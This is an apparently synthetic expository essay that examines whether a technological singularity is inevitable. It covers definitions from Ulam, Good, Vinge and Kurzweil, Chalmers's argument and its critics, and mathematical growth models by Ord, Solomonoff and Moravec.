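# Is a technological singularity inevitable? Self-reinforcing growth and slow intellectual progress

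## What is meant by a singularity, and by calling it inevitable

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point in history at which technology, and machine intelligence in particular, advances so far or so fast that human affairs can no longer go on as before. In the usual account, people build a machine that designs machines better than they do, that machine designs a better one, and this feedback loop continues until human intelligence is far behind. Many who give this account also call the singularity inevitable, meaning that it must happen sooner or later.

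One simple argument that a singularity has to come extrapolates from the past. Intelligence, or at least what it produces, has been growing for a very long time. Evolution led from the first nervous systems to the human brain, and people have since spent several thousand years accumulating writing, mathematics and science. If this growth continues, the argument goes, it will pass any given level, so a singularity must come. But a quantity can grow forever and stay below a ceiling. The larger problem is that few people would call the evolution of the brain or the history of science a singularity. If the word means something more than growth, past growth does not establish that a singularity is coming. The claim is easier to defend, but much less interesting, if it means only that growth will continue. The definition therefore matters, and writers have used the word to mean rather different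 things.

### Where the word comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does when x reaches zero. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the word to technology in *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of his friend, who was one of the founders of computing. Ulam recalled a conversation about how the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it brought to human life seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in history, beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue.

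That single sentence is in Ulam's words, not von Neumann's, and does not mention thinking machines. In the preceding sentence, Ulam quotes von Neumann's worry that humanity might one day lose its curiosity about science, so von Neumann may not have taken continued progress for granted. Later writers have read more into the remark. Eden (2016) writes in *The Singularity Controversy* that von Neumann forecast the singularity's arrival, which is more than Ulam reports.

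The feedback loop comes from the statistician I. J. Good. As the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) explains in *The Singularity*, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be what Good called an intelligence explosion. Ulam described technology speeding up, which could happen with people still doing the inventing, but in Good's argument machines take over that work. Good also treated the machine's arrival as something that depends on people. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early, which would make little sense to urge if people could not affect the timing.

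The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge made the singularity famous. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) centred the idea on superhuman intelligence and listed several ways to get it: computers or large networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. Von Neumann, by contrast, seemed to Vinge to be thinking of "normal progress". Without superhuman intelligence, Vinge thought, humanity would get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed.

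The inventor Ray Kurzweil's *Reinventing humanity* (2006) defines the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so fast and far-reaching that it alters human existence irreversibly. The definition rests on his "law of accelerating returns", the claim that technological progress is exponential. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil grants that growth rates will remain finite and will only look vertical. He also writes that the trend is reaching the "knee of the curve", where exponential growth becomes noticeable. But an exponential curve has no knee, because it has the same shape everywhere, and where it seems to bend depends on the scale of the axes. Kurzweil's singularity is thus largely a later stretch of the growth already under way.

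The simple argument nearly works on Kurzweil's definition, provided that the exponential law holds and continues to hold, but it fails on Good's because his definition requires something that has not happened before.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, drew similar distinctions in *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007). He separated Accelerating Change (Kurzweil), the Event Horizon (Vinge, for whom the future past superhuman intelligence becomes unpredictable) and the Intelligence Explosion (Good, and Yudkowsky himself). These views support one another in their modest forms but conflict in their strong forms. For example, someone might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099. That contradicts Vinge by predicting anything about 2099, and contradicts Good by assuming that progress keeps its old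 pace after machines have taken over the designing. So a long, smooth curve of past progress, which is Kurzweil's best evidence, is not automatically evidence for Good's explosion.

One can also accept most of this picture without calling it a singularity. Eden finds that every careful account includes acceleration, superintelligence, and a discontinuity, meaning a break with everything before. The physicist Eric Chaisson, whom Eden discusses, accepts the first two but rejects the discontinuity. He argues that on a cosmic scale there is no reason to rank the next step above earlier ones.

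Chalmers separates a loose sense of "singularity" (ever faster change with unpredictable results) from a very strict one (speed and intelligence going to infinity), and takes Good's intelligence explosion as the core sense between them. A workable definition close to that core is growth in intelligence that feeds back into further growth strongly enough to speed up, and that carries intelligence far beyond the human level. "Avalanche growth" fairly describes the feedback, and the avalanche assumption is the premise that machine intelligence will grow in this way once machines can improve machines. Vinge also mentions an avalanche, but his point is that small things set off even the largest one, so people still have some say in how it starts.

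### Telling an avalanche from slow progress

Vinge thinks the best analogy for the singularity is the evolutionary past. Animals adapt to many problems no faster than natural selection can work. Humans can run through "what if" questions in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thinks machines that ran such simulations much faster still would leave the human past behind as humans left the other animals. The analogy gives some reason to expect a jump in pace when a new kind of problem-solver appears, but much less reason to expect the pace to keep rising afterwards. Humans have had their advantage over natural selection throughout history without redesigning the brains that gave it to them.

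At least three questions can separate an avalanche from the slow sort of progress, in which gains take generations or longer:

1. Does the loop close, so that the thing being improved does the next round of improving?
2. Does growth speed up?
3. Is it fast compared with a human life?

It is easy to assume that the answers go together, and they need not.

Yudkowsky puts great weight on the idea that technology that improves intelligence "closes the loop", because intelligence has always been the source of technology. But loops of this general kind are common. The economist Robin Hanson, in the 2008 post *Fund UberTool?*, points out that companies that make and improve tools use tools to do it, and that the chains of tools improving tools can run in circles. A lathe, for example, cuts parts for a better lathe. Machine shops have been doing this for a long time without runaway growth. The outcome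 depends on how much each turn of the loop adds. Yudkowsky compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement must set off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. Below that threshold the reaction dies down, even though the loop is closed.

Growth can also speed up without a closed loop of this sort. Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, one of Eden's examples, lists milestones in biological evolution that arrive at an accelerating pace, from complex cells through vertebrates, mammals and primates to *Homo sapiens*. The trend may be a product of which milestones were chosen. Even if it is real, early primates did not design later ones, and the acceleration took place over spans too long for anyone to notice in a lifetime.

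Growth can speed up in a looser sense, when the amount added each year rises, or in a stricter sense, when the percentage growth rate rises. A savings account with a fixed interest rate speeds up only in the looser sense, because it gains more money each year but the percentage never changes. If human knowledge grew by a tenth of a percent a year because existing knowledge helps people find more, it would double in roughly 700 years. This growth would be self-reinforcing, and every century would add more than the last, but a person would see little of it in a lifetime. Much of the difference between slow progress and explosive growth can therefore depend on how large the percentage is and whether it rises.

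Computers have been getting noticeably faster within a few years at a time. A doubling every two years is quick by the standard of a human life, even if the interval never shortens. If the designers are machines that run on the new chips, each doubling could shorten the wait for the next, and steady growth might become runaway growth. How long each turn of the loop takes is a separate question. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes a loop through AI software, whose main delay is training new models, from a loop through chip production, whose delay is building new factories. The chip production loop could be closed and strong but still slow.

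### The level and the manner of reaching it

Superintelligence is a level of intelligence, which Chalmers puts at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The definition doesn't specify how quickly machines must reach that level. They might reach it in a month, or after five hundred years of work by human engineers with almost no feedback. Self-reinforcing growth could also start among fairly unintelligent machines, speed up for a while, and level off far below human intelligence.

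A superhuman level of intelligence is easy to confuse with runaway growth in intelligence, and Vinge confuses them. He writes that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", but later he imagines a future in which hardware progress stalls and says it would lack the "intellectual runaway", which he also calls the essence. His thought experiment about a dog shows why speed can't substitute for level. Even if a dog's mind ran very fast, a thousand years of a dog's life might not add up to one human insight.

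Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) combine both ideas in one definition: an intelligence explosion is a chain of events by which human-level AI leads, "fairly rapidly", to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. The definition is legitimate, but with it, an argument that machines will one day reach that level can be mistaken for an argument that they will reach it through a rapid chain of events, even if nothing has been offered to support "fairly rapidly". The simple argument from past growth has this weakness, since it shows at most that machines will reach the level. Chalmers is more careful, and adds a separate assumption about fast hardware when he wants to say "soon".

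### How strong is "inevitable"?

The strongest claim is that a singularity will come whatever anyone does. Vinge makes this claim on the condition that a singularity is possible: "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He argues that every advance in automation gives a competitive advantage, whether economic, military or even artistic, so a law against such advances only ensures that somebody else makes them first. He thinks this would hold even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it.

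Vinge's claim is conditional, however. He takes seriously the possibility that machines cannot think, for the reasons Roger Penrose and John Searle had given, or that single neurons compute far more than most researchers supposed. If neurons do compute that much, the computers of 1992 might have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain, and a singularity might never happen. So he holds that a singularity is inevitable as far as human choice goes, but leaves open whether it is possible at all. Kurzweil has a reputation for going further. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) credits him with the view that the exponential trend itself proves the singularity "not just likely but inevitable".

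A weaker claim is that a singularity will come "absent defeaters", as Chalmers puts it. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. It could be a nuclear war, a decision to stop or a lack of interest. Chalmers does not count everything that might prevent a singularity as a defeater, since that would make the claim almost a tautology. For example, if clever machines turned out to be unable to make much cleverer ones, the claim would be false, even with no defeaters.

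"Inevitable" may also be used loosely to mean "probable". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and he was wrong about the date. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. In 2010, Chalmers put the probability of human-level AI before 2100 at over one-half. These estimates all concern the arrival of a machine with a certain level of intelligence. None of these writers gives separate odds for the intelligence explosion that is supposed to follow, though Good comes about as close as any of them when he says it would "unquestionably" happen.

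Different evidence bears on each claim. Finding one workable way to stop a singularity would refute the claim that it will come whatever anyone does, but it would not affect Chalmers's version, since he already allows for that possibility. Evidence that each round of improvement yields less than the last would count against both. It would count less against the weaker claim that superintelligence will arrive eventually, because slow progress might also produce it.

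## Does the philosophical argument need the avalanche?

The most careful case for a singularity is Chalmers's 2010 argument, which builds on Good's remark about machines that design better machines. Chalmers wrote it as a list of premises so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is wrong. The list also shows that most of the argument doesn't assume intelligence will grow like an avalanche.

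### The premises and their dates

The argument uses three labels for levels of machine intelligence. "AI" means a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" means one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is superintelligence, with the gap between mouse and human as the yardstick. Slightly shortened, the argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
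3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Every line also carries the words "absent defeaters".

Chalmers reads "before long" as "within centuries" and "soon after" as "within decades". "Before too long" in the conclusion covers both periods, so it also means roughly "within centuries", give or take an extra century. He thinks "within years" would be a reasonable reading of "soon after", but he prefers "within decades" because it is more cautious and the conclusion is still interesting. These readings are so loose that AI in 2200, AI+ in 2240 and AI++ in 2280 would fit every line of the argument, though few people would picture that as an explosion.

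Two arguments support the claim that there will be AI. One is that the brain is a machine and people will be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Such a simulation would count as AI, because Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. Neither argument involves machines improving machines. Human engineers could do all the work, even if they progressed slowly.

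Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom found a weakness in the evolutionary argument. Even if intelligence evolves on only a tiny fraction of planets, anyone who wonders about it must live on one of them, so we can infer little from its evolution on Earth about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. In a 2012 reply to his commentators, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role and relied mainly on brain simulation.

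Simulation helps less with the step from AI to AI+, however. That step assumes that people will build AI by an "extendible" method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children is not extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce cleverer children. Simulating brains may not be either, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original. Chalmers answers that simulated brains running on fast computers could help people find an extendible method, and that machine learning would probably be one from the start. This is plausible, but it makes "soon after" depend on how people first build AI. The step to AI+ still doesn't involve an avalanche, since a limited improvement is enough and human engineers could make it.

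### The proof by induction

In the step from AI+ to AI++, by contrast, machines do the designing. Chalmers supports this step with a proof by induction, which shows that a claim is true of a first case, and that whenever it is true of one case it is true of the next. The proof's crucial assumption is his "proportionality thesis", that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

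Suppose that people have an intelligence of 1, and that the best machine they can design has an intelligence of 1.1. By the proportionality thesis, the best machine that this machine can design is at least 1.1 times as intelligent as the best that people can design, so its intelligence is at least 1.21. The same reasoning applies to every later machine. After n generations, intelligence is at least 1.1 to the power n, which passes any level if n is large enough. If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, the machines reach it within 49 generations.

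Chalmers points out that the proportionality thesis only has to hold within one type of system, for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. But the proof does need a scale on which "10 percent more intelligent" means something. He grants that the proof would almost certainly fail on some other scale, perhaps a logarithmic one, so he asks for a scale that roughly matches our intuitions. IQ scores don't provide one, because they only rank people against one another.

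The proof also works for growth that doesn't accelerate. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers states the thesis in terms of differences. If designers are more intelligent by some amount, the systems they can design are more intelligent by the same amount. If intelligence starts at 1 and the first gain is 0.1, it rises to 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and so on, and reaches 100 after 990 generations. Each generation adds the same amount, so growth per generation never speeds up, even in the loose sense that a savings account's growth does as interest compounds.

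### Generations and years

The proof doesn't refer to time. In it, n is the number of generations of machines, and a generation might take a month or a century. With gains of 10 percent, 49 generations take about four years if each lasts a month, 98 years if each lasts two years, and 1,225 years if each lasts 25 years, roughly a human generation. If the first generation takes a month and each one takes twice as long as the one before, the total is about 47 trillion years. The proportionality thesis is true in all four cases, and all four end in superintelligence if the process continues.

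Chalmers notes that the conclusion of the induction leaves out "soon after". He restores it by adding the premise that machines above the human level will run on hardware much faster than our own, so the later steps are likely to take much less time than the first.

The case for speed in this step therefore rests entirely on a premise that he mentions in one sentence. The proportionality thesis can't establish that speed, because he treats speed and intelligence as separate, and a machine that merely runs faster doesn't count as more intelligent. He also thinks the biggest bottleneck on the way to AI is software, so hardware trends are a poor guide to when AI will arrive. Faster hardware would shorten the time a machine spends thinking. But if half of a two-year generation goes to building equipment and waiting for experiments, even infinitely fast thinking would only cut the generation to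 one year and the total from 98 years to 49, which is just barely "within decades".

### Has the singularity already happened?

An argument that works at any speed might prove too much. In *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, the philosopher Jesse Prinz (2012) objects that Chalmers's reasoning would imply, by induction, that the singularity already exists.

Chalmers, in his reply to Prinz, says that Prinz relies on Bostrom's simulation argument. Superintelligent beings could run enormous numbers of simulated worlds, and the people in those worlds would far outnumber the people outside them. So anyone who thinks a singularity is likely should suspect that one has already happened and that we live in one of its simulations. Prinz adds that our creators would probably destroy us before we reached AI++ and became a threat to them. Awret (2012), in his *Introduction* to the journal symposium on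 Chalmers's article, summarises the position as a dilemma: either we are already uploads (minds running on a computer) and the singularity is here, or we are not and it will never come.

Chalmers has some sympathy with the simulation argument but doubts that it leads to doom. Superintelligent beings would probably run millions of simulations at a time without watching them, and collect the statistics at the end. People in an unwatched simulation would pose little danger to its creators, who would have little reason to destroy them. Prinz also suggested that we might destroy ourselves in more ordinary ways, such as through disease or weapons. Chalmers accepts this possibility, since he claims only that a singularity will come absent defeaters.

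Neither side of this exchange depends on how fast intelligence grows. The creators of our world would have to be superintelligent, but they could have taken a million years to become so. If Prinz's reasoning works, superintelligence already exists, but an avalanche may or may not have produced it.

A version of the objection that stays within known history is harder to answer. Humans descend from an early mammal about as intelligent as a mouse, through a series of gains in intelligence over tens of millions of years. Chalmers describes AI++ as exceeding the most intelligent humans by as much as they exceed a mouse. If any series of gains that ends so far above its starting point is a singularity, there has already been one.

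The obvious answer is that such a slow series of gains is not an explosion. Chalmers gives much the same answer to Hanson, who had complained that the argument's conclusion was too weak to be significant, because intelligence is already growing in other ways that would lead to AI++ by themselves. One of them is the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores by about three points per decade. Chalmers replies that Hanson ignores "the crucial temporal element". At that rate, scores would rise 90 points in 300 years, which is AI+ at best. Cultural development may be more powerful, and Hanson thinks it has already raised the intelligence of whole communities by as much as the gap between mouse and human. But that took about 100,000 years, and Chalmers sees no argument that a similar gain will happen within a few centuries.

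This answer would be rather trivial if it only meant that nobody uses the word "singularity" for slow processes. Whether it means more than that depends on the slow process in question.

Chalmers allows in a footnote that evolution might be an indirect example of less intelligent systems creating more intelligent ones, but says that he has a more direct kind of creation in mind. This distinction reflects a real difference in causes, though it looks like another convenient definition. An ape is more intelligent than a mouse, but its intelligence gives it no direct way to produce more intelligent offspring. Natural selection produces them, and it doesn't get better at this in proportion to the animals' intelligence. The proportionality thesis is therefore false of evolution, and the proof by induction doesn't apply to it, even though evolution did produce more intelligent animals.

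Human learning is a less clear case. Knowledge helps people find more knowledge, and schools and writing make them better at finding it. But human brains have stayed much the same, so this loop improves only part of what makes people intelligent. Human learning differs greatly from machines that redesign themselves completely, but only in degree.

Suppose that machines design better machines, that the proportionality thesis is true of them, and that each generation takes 25 years. Superintelligence would then arrive after 1,225 years by the mechanism that Good described. In 2010, Chalmers summed up his analysis as "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation = singularity". He meant that some ability increases the power to create more of itself, that other important abilities increase with it, and that somebody uses it. This formula has no term for time, so the 1,225-year process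 satisfies it. The process doesn't meet the definition Chalmers gave in 2012, which requires a "rapid increase" in intelligence.

So in this case the answer does depend on a definition. The definition is useful because people with 1,225 years to respond are in a very different position from people with four, but it gives no reason to expect the four-year case.

### How good is the evidence for proportionality?

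The loop depends on the proportionality thesis whether it runs quickly or slowly, and there is rather little evidence for the thesis. Chalmers expects that a 10 percent increase in the relevant abilities would lead to all sorts of breakthroughs, and so to a gain of more than 10 percent in the next generation. As an example, he suggests that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designs nothing of importance.

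In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) calls this the observational argument and raises two objections to it. One is that it relies on a single observation from the very beginning of computing. He grants that small differences between designers mattered a great deal then, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. But a single observation can't show whether those differences would keep mattering as much through a long series of improvements.

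Thorstad also objects that the argument switches between intelligence and design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may well have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers, so greater intelligence does not reliably bring greater design ability. Thorstad considers an obvious repair, which is to speak only of design ability. A small difference in design ability between two people would then have to produce a large difference in the design ability of their machines. But it is not clear that Turing's machines could design anything at all, or that the difference between the people was small. Turing's work is a good reason to think that he was a far better designer than most people.

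These objections seem right to me as far as the example goes—

a single comparison between two people can't support a claim about 49 generations of machines. But Chalmers does not pretend to have a proof. He claims only "some plausibility" for the thesis, and says that diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to a singularity. Thorstad takes away the main support for the thesis without showing that it is false. For that he relies on other considerations, such as the tendency of research to get harder as the easy discoveries run out.

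The AI researcher Drew McDermott raised the problem of diminishing returns in the 2012 symposium. If each gain is much smaller than the one before, the total approaches a limit. With gains of 10 percent, 5 percent, 2.5 percent and so on, the total gain never passes about 21 percent, however many generations there are. Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked a definition, since a new generation in the proof must improve on the last by at least a fixed amount. This is correct, but the definition doesn't ensure that real gains stay that large. If they shrink as in McDermott's example, the chain of generations ends, and the premise that there is always a next one is false.

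The computer scientist Toby Walsh has made the gap between intelligence and design ability into a general objection, which he calls the meta-intelligence argument. He argues that being good at a task differs from being good at improving one's ability to do it. A chess program can beat every human player and still be unable to write any program, including a better chess program.

Chalmers's 2010 article already contains the beginnings of a reply. Chalmers says the argument works for any ability, not just intelligence, if increases in that ability bring proportionate increases in the power to create systems that have it. His example is programming. Improving a program is itself a programming task, so the gap that Walsh describes is much narrower for programming than for chess, though it may not close completely. A machine that writes code 10 percent better might still lack ideas about what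 code to write, in which case its successor would not be another 10 percent better.

Chalmers's answer to another commentator, Igor Aleksander, also suggests a response to Walsh. Aleksander thought that designing a system more intelligent than ourselves would require complete knowledge of our own minds. Chalmers replies that machine learning and artificial evolution might produce intelligence by quite different routes, without that knowledge. Similarly, a designer with a good way to search for improvements to a skill and test the results may not need to understand the skill very well. This weakens Walsh's objection, but progress then depends on how quickly the search finds improvements, and a more intelligent designer might speed that up a lot or only slightly.

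Even if programming ability exploded, other abilities might not follow. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle, and thinks a machine's intelligence might correlate more closely with skill at calculation than with wisdom. He points out that a machine that is brilliant at programming but hopeless at biology might still write a program that is good at biology. That is possible, but the proof by induction doesn't establish it either.

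### What requires an avalanche

Superintelligence could arrive eventually without an avalanche. Human engineers might reach it by improving machines in equal steps for a thousand years, with no help from the machines, if there is enough room above the human level and the gains don't shrink too quickly. Chalmers says it would be extremely surprising if evolution had come close to the highest possible intelligence. That is a good reason to expect some room, but a weaker reason to expect a gap as large as the one between a mouse and a human. He adds that speed might make up for a lack of room, since a being that did the work of the Manhattan Project in one second would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs. But by his own rule, speed doesn't count as intelligence, and Vinge's example of a fast-thinking dog suggests that speed can't always replace intelligence.

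For superintelligence to arrive soon, intelligence must grow fast, but its growth need not accelerate. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing by 2 percent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, while intelligence doubling every two years would take twenty. The second rate is constant and would easily satisfy "within decades". So even superintelligence soon doesn't strictly require an avalanche, but without one we need another reason to expect a high growth rate. The obvious candidate is the growth of computer hardware, but Thorstad doubts that it is enough. The number of transistors on the best chips increased by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, and hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

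A singularity requires an avalanche by definition, but the proof by induction does not establish one. If every generation gains 10 percent and takes the same time, the absolute gains get larger but the percentage growth rate stays constant. For that rate to rise, each generation has to bring a bigger percentage gain than the last or take less time. Chalmers expects both, but he supports the bigger gains mainly with the example of Turing and the shorter times with a sentence about hardware.

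A closed loop is also not enough to produce a singularity. After a talk at Berkeley, a teacher in the audience gave Chalmers an example of this, which he turned into a parody of Good's argument. A superteacher is someone whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Chalmers doubts that we could train a superteacher. He also doubts that a teacher who is 10 percent better produces pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and suspects that the limits of the brain would lead to diminishing returns. He thinks a defender of the original argument could say that designing AI is different in these respects. It may be, but the difference would have to lie in how much each round adds and how long it takes, since teachers have been teaching teachers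 for thousands of years.

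## What mathematical models say about runaway growth

A mathematical model can vary how much each round of improvement adds while holding fixed how long each round takes, or the reverse. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) reviews more than a dozen such models. Sandberg values them more for making assumptions explicit than for their predictions. They can show which assumptions lead to runaway growth, but not how machine intelligence will actually grow.

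### The strength of the feedback

The simplest useful model is a single equation:

rate of growth = k × A^p

Here A is the level of intelligence, or of whatever else is growing, and k sets how fast growth starts. The growth exponent, p, sets how strongly the level of A affects its further growth. At p = 0 there is no feedback, and A rises by the same amount every year. At p = 1, A grows by a constant percentage each year, which is exponential growth. When p is between 0 and 1, A gains more each year than the year before, but its percentage growth rate falls. When p is above 1, the percentage growth rate also rises.

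Suppose that A starts at 1 and at first grows at a rate of 10 percent a year, which makes k equal to 0.1.

| p | Growth rate once A is 100 | Years to reach 1,000 | Years to reach 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% a year | 9,990 | 9,999,990 |
| 0.5 | 1% a year | 612 | 19,980 |
| 1 | 10% a year | 69 | 138 |
| 1.5 | 100% a year | 19.4 | 19.98 |

At p = 1.5, A grows from a thousand to a million in about seven months and passes every finite level before the end of year 20, which makes the growth singular.

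Only p = 1.5 gives an avalanche, but A passes 1,000 and 1 million in every row and would eventually pass any other level. Even at p = -1, where a tenfold rise in A cuts the amount added per year to a tenth, A reaches 1,000 after about five million years. In this model, a claim that machines will eventually pass a given level can therefore be right at any value of p, but the wait could be two decades or ten millennia, depending on p.

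However, the model makes this conclusion a little too easy to reach, because it has no ceiling and its diminishing returns slow growth without ever stopping it. Other equations level off, and the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this one doesn't because it uses a power of A.

Ord also explains how p might exceed 1. He starts from the economist Charles Jones's model of research, in which two things slow progress. Researchers duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number less than doubles their output, and ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Progress is proportional to L^λ × A^(1-β), where L is the number of researchers, λ is at most 1, and β is above 0. If L is fixed, progress is slower than exponential because the exponent on A, 1-β, is below 1.

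If AI systems do all the research and A is the efficiency with which they use computing power, doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers that the same computers can run. L then grows in proportion to A, and the exponent becomes 1+λ-β. With invented values of 0.6 for λ and 0.4 for β, the exponent rises from 0.6 to 1.2. Automating the research has turned slow progress into runaway growth, even though ideas are exactly as hard to find as before. (The economist Michael Kremer's model of population growth produces runaway growth for a similar reason, with people in place of machines.) If β were 0.7, the same change would raise the exponent only to 0.9, and growth would not run away. The outcome depends on whether λ is greater than β, which the model does not determine.

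This model describes AI labour becoming more plentiful, not more intelligent. Ord regards it as something of a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent. But he adds that nobody has modelled an explosion of intelligence itself.

### Speeding up without a singularity

In the power model, any growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the model. He lets the rate of growth be any function of A and asks how long A would take to rise from its starting level to infinity. The time for each small step is the size of the step divided by the rate of growth at that level. If these times add up to a finite total, A reaches infinity in finite time. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. Growth must also stay above zero throughout, or A stops rising. In the example above, the total is 20 years at p = 1.5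 and infinite at p = 1.

Growth at a rate of A × log A falls between these cases. The percentage growth rate rises slowly, by a fixed amount each time A doubles, so growth is faster than exponential. But the doubling times add up to infinity, so A stays finite at every date. It grows as a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent also grows exponentially.

The roboticist Hans Moravec had found the same thing in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003). He made growth proportional to A × (1 + log A), so that it can start from A = 1. If growth again begins at 10 percent a year, A reaches 1,000 in 20.7 years and a million in 27. The first thousandfold increase takes hardly longer than at p = 1.5, but there is no singularity. Squaring the factor in brackets produces a singularity at year 10.

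Moravec was surprised that setting the exponent to 2 produced a singularity, but in his equations any exponent p above 1 produces one. The singularity comes later as p approaches 1. With the same initial growth rate of 10 percent, it comes in year 100 for p = 1.1 and year 1,000 for p = 1.01. At p = 1.01, A takes about 67 years to reach 1,000, compared with 69 for plain exponential growth. The two curves would be hard to tell apart over that range, although only the first ends in a singularity.

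This makes it hard to detect a coming singularity by measuring growth. Whether the times add up to a finite total depends on the whole growth curve, because faster growth over one stretch can make up for slower growth over another. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor exclude a singularity without strong assumptions about the curve's form. He would still treat a measured exponent above 1 as limited evidence for a singularity.

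The problem matters less for someone who only wants to know how fast the next thousandfold increase will be. Growth at a rate of A × (1 + log A) has no singularity, but over that range it is more than three times as fast as growth at a rate of A^p with p = 1.01, which has one.

Ord thinks A log A growth could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of that number, because they learn a little from one another. But he admits that the range of such functions is narrow, and a little duplication of work could push growth out of it. Ray Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of the singularity, had defended the same formula, which does not produce a mathematical singularity, in a 2003 exchange with Moravec and Vinge. He argued that the value of a network to each user rises with the logarithm of its size, so its total value is the number of users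 times that logarithm. According to Ord, Kurzweil also thought a true mathematical singularity unlikely, because he could not see how a finite world would yield infinite knowledge.

In an earlier model, Kurzweil had reached double exponential growth by a different route. Knowledge grows in proportion to itself, which alone would give a plain exponential, and the computing resources devoted to it also grow exponentially. Sandberg objects that it is unclear why those resources should follow a fixed schedule instead of growing faster as knowledge grows. He says that any such feedback would give the model a singularity. This is slightly too strong, since resources that grew only with the logarithm of knowledge would lead back to A log A, without a singularity. But Kurzweil's result does depend heavily on the equation he chose for resources.

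### Machines that speed up their own improvement

These equations do not specify the physical mechanism behind the feedback. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985) proposed the falling cost of computing. He assumed that this cost halved about every four years, at a rate proportional to the number of computer scientists. Once there are as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the cost halves every two years. Cheaper computing then allows more artificial computer scientists, who shorten the halving time again.

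When the machines greatly outnumber the people, the whole community grows at a rate roughly proportional to the square of its size, so p is about 2. Solomonoff calculated how long the size would take to become infinite, starting from the point where machines begin to matter. He got 4.62 years if each year's spending could buy, at the starting price, a machine workforce equal to the human one. With a tenth of that spending he got 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51 years. Cutting the budget by a factor of a hundred makes the time to the singularity less than five times as long, which is typical of strong feedback.

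Solomonoff did not believe growth would actually reach infinity. He thought that equations like these stop being valid as they approach it, and that their weak point was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. Past price drops had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and for technologies nobody had yet discovered he had only "a faith based on performance of the past". He instead estimated that the community would be at least 100 times as large as the present one after 11 years. He compared this to a century of inventions, from cars and rockets to lasers and computers, arriving in a single year.

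*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) splits the growth of knowledge into a human part and a machine part. In the model, each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers by the same factor. If only people add knowledge, at a steady pace, computer speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If only computers add knowledge, in proportion to their speed, there is a singularity. If both contribute, growth looks like Moore's law for a long time before it turns sharply upwards.

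In Moravec's equations, the turn to runaway growth would come with little warning. If human effort alone doubles computer speed every two years, the singularity comes less than nine years after computers start contributing one-twentieth as much as people. When they reach that level, their speed is only about 5 percent above the plain exponential, so someone looking at the curve could reasonably conclude that nothing unusual was happening.

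But this result assumes that every piece of knowledge multiplies the effect of all the others, which Moravec called "surely too optimistic". New discoveries often make old ones obsolete. He found that a singularity still occurred under weaker assumptions than he expected. The model produced one when speed was proportional to the square of knowledge, but only exponential growth when speed was proportional to knowledge itself.

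Solomonoff and Moravec also make the more basic assumption that a constant number of human researchers would keep computing power doubling at regular intervals. Ord notes that sustaining Moore's law has taken more and more labour and capital. If constant effort yields slower and slower doublings, adding machine researchers has to make up for that slowdown before it can shorten the doubling time.

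### How long each round takes

All the equations so far treat improvement as continuous, as if a machine became slightly better at research at every instant and immediately used the gain. Real feedback happens in steps. Ord's example is a microphone placed 30 metres from its own loudspeaker. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps of that length. Such steps are usually too short to matter in a sound system, but in AI they could last months or years, since someone or something has to design, train and test each new system before it can help with the next.

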